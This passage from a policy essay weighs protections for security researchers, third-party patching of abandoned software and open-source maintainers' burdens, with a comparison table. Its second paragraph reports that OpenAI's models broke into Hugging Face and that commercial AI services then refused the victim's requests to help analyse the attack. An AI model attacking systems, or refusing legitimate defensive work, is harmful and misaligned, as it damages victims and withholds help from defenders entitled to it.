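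### Legal protection for outside researchers

A vendor that expects outsiders to find its flaws has more reason to look first, so several groups want to make outside research legally safer. A vendor can publish a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. The disclose.io project offers model terms for such promises, and notes in *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* that most anti-hacking laws predate the idea of hacking for good. A law that protected researchers whatever the vendor promised would be stronger. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue under that law.

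New AI laws could also make security research harder. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten American state bills on advanced AI has a safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate AI developers, whose tools researchers depend on. Michigan's bill, for example, would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by blocking security work altogether. Such blocking can hinder defenders. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial AI services refused Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, and it turned to an open Chinese model.

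Vendors may object that criminals would pose as researchers. A law could limit protection to people who report a flaw promptly and take no more data than they need to prove it. Someone selling the flaw would not meet those conditions. A harder problem is that more research means more reports, and Aspen Digital concludes that checking findings and repairing flaws, rather than discovering them, now limit progress. Vendors could reasonably insist that reports meet a standard of proof before any deadline begins.

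Legal protection for researchers helps most with products that outsiders can obtain. Researchers can't easily get a copy of a billing system used by 40 hospitals, and its licence may forbid customers from letting anyone test it. If the law overrode such terms, one of the hospitals could invite a researcher to examine its copy, and the supplier could no longer assume that nobody would test it.

### Letting others patch abandoned products

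When a vendor abandons a product, its customers may know about a flaw they can't repair. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that licences will have to change before customers can use AI to patch the programs they run, because vendors currently control when security patches appear. He leaves the details to policymakers. A workable rule might apply only after a vendor stops issuing security updates. It would let customers, or firms they hire, alter the program to remove a flaw, and would require the vendor to release whatever they need to do so. A recital of the CRA already encourages vendors to consider releasing source code when support ends, but does not oblige them to.

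Outsiders can also make matters worse. Schneier doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching often requires testing and understanding the whole system. In safety-regulated industries, customers may need approval before changing anything, and some devices can't accept patches. But customers bear the losses from both the flaw and a bad patch, so they have more reason to weigh the two risks than a vendor that no longer supports the product. Where nobody can patch a program, Schneier suggests AI tools that block malicious data before it reaches the old software.

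The rule would also have to settle who pays when a patch fails. Making the vendor pay for someone else's mistake would be unfair, but if the patch's author had to cover every loss, few firms would work on hospital systems at an affordable price. A duty to hand over source code might also encourage vendors that want to keep their code secret to support their products for longer.

### How the proposals compare

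In the table, "D" marks answers based on data and "A" marks answers based on argument. The data come from related settings, such as pollution audits or the flaws that outsiders found in 2026. Nobody has yet observed software vendors before and after any of these rules took effect.

| Proposal | Does it keep looking for flaws worthwhile? | Does it allow for limited repair capacity? | Does it reach legacy products? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
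|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempsey's liability for basic defects, with a safe harbour | For listed defects (A) | Less so for listed defects (A) | Only if the law covers past sales (A) | Yes for listed defects, by examining the product (D) |
| Musser's limit on who may sue | Once competent developers routinely scan (A) | Yes, courts can weigh priorities (A) | Only if the law covers past sales and a contract exists (A) | Mostly in lawsuits, where written records may be thin (D) |
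| Sistany's coverage figure, with an outside record | Yes, if a narrower search would show (A) | Partly, since it reveals the backlog (A) | Only when there is a new release (A) | Yes, unless the vendor scans in secret (A) |
| Figures in purchasing contracts | Yes, if the contract sets the scope of scans (A) | Yes, buyer and vendor can agree priorities (A) | When a support contract comes up for renewal (A) | By audit, or through insiders (D) |
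| Protection for researchers | Yes, through outside pressure (D) | No, it adds reports (D) | Where researchers can get a copy (D) | Yes, researchers do the checking (D) |
| Patching by customers or third parties | Little effect on the vendor (A) | Yes, it adds people who can repair (A) | Yes, if the product can accept patches (A) | Only by testing each customer's copy (A) |

Protecting researchers has the most support from data, but the same data show that it would add to vendors' backlogs. Third-party patching would reach the most old products but has the least evidence behind it.

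### Open-source maintainers

Most of these rules assume a vendor with sales revenue. A volunteer who maintains a free component has no revenue to pay damages or hire engineers, so liability would more likely end the project than improve it. Musser reports that none of the 123 works in the DFRLab survey favoured making open-source developers liable. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has since supported doing so, though he acknowledges that this view is unconventional. Musser's own rule would exempt volunteers without a special clause, because they have no contract with their users. Customers who buy a supported version of the same code from a company could sue that company.

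A coverage target would be no more useful for volunteers. Maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Penalising low coverage would give volunteers a reason to abandon the project or refuse reports.

Companies that sell products containing open-source components do have money and engineers. Their coverage figures should therefore include flaws in the open-source code they ship. Otherwise, a vendor could improve its score by classing a flaw as someone else's. From December 2027, the CRA will require a vendor that finds a flaw in a component to report it to the maintainer, and to share its fix if it has written one. A tested fix saves the maintainer much of the work of dealing with a report. Several industry programmes, including Alpha-Omega and Patch the Planet, also help to scan and patch open-source code, but Aspen Digital notes that most give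 maintainers no say in how they are run.

Open-source licences already let anyone patch an abandoned project, but someone has to do the work, and users have to learn that a repaired version exists.
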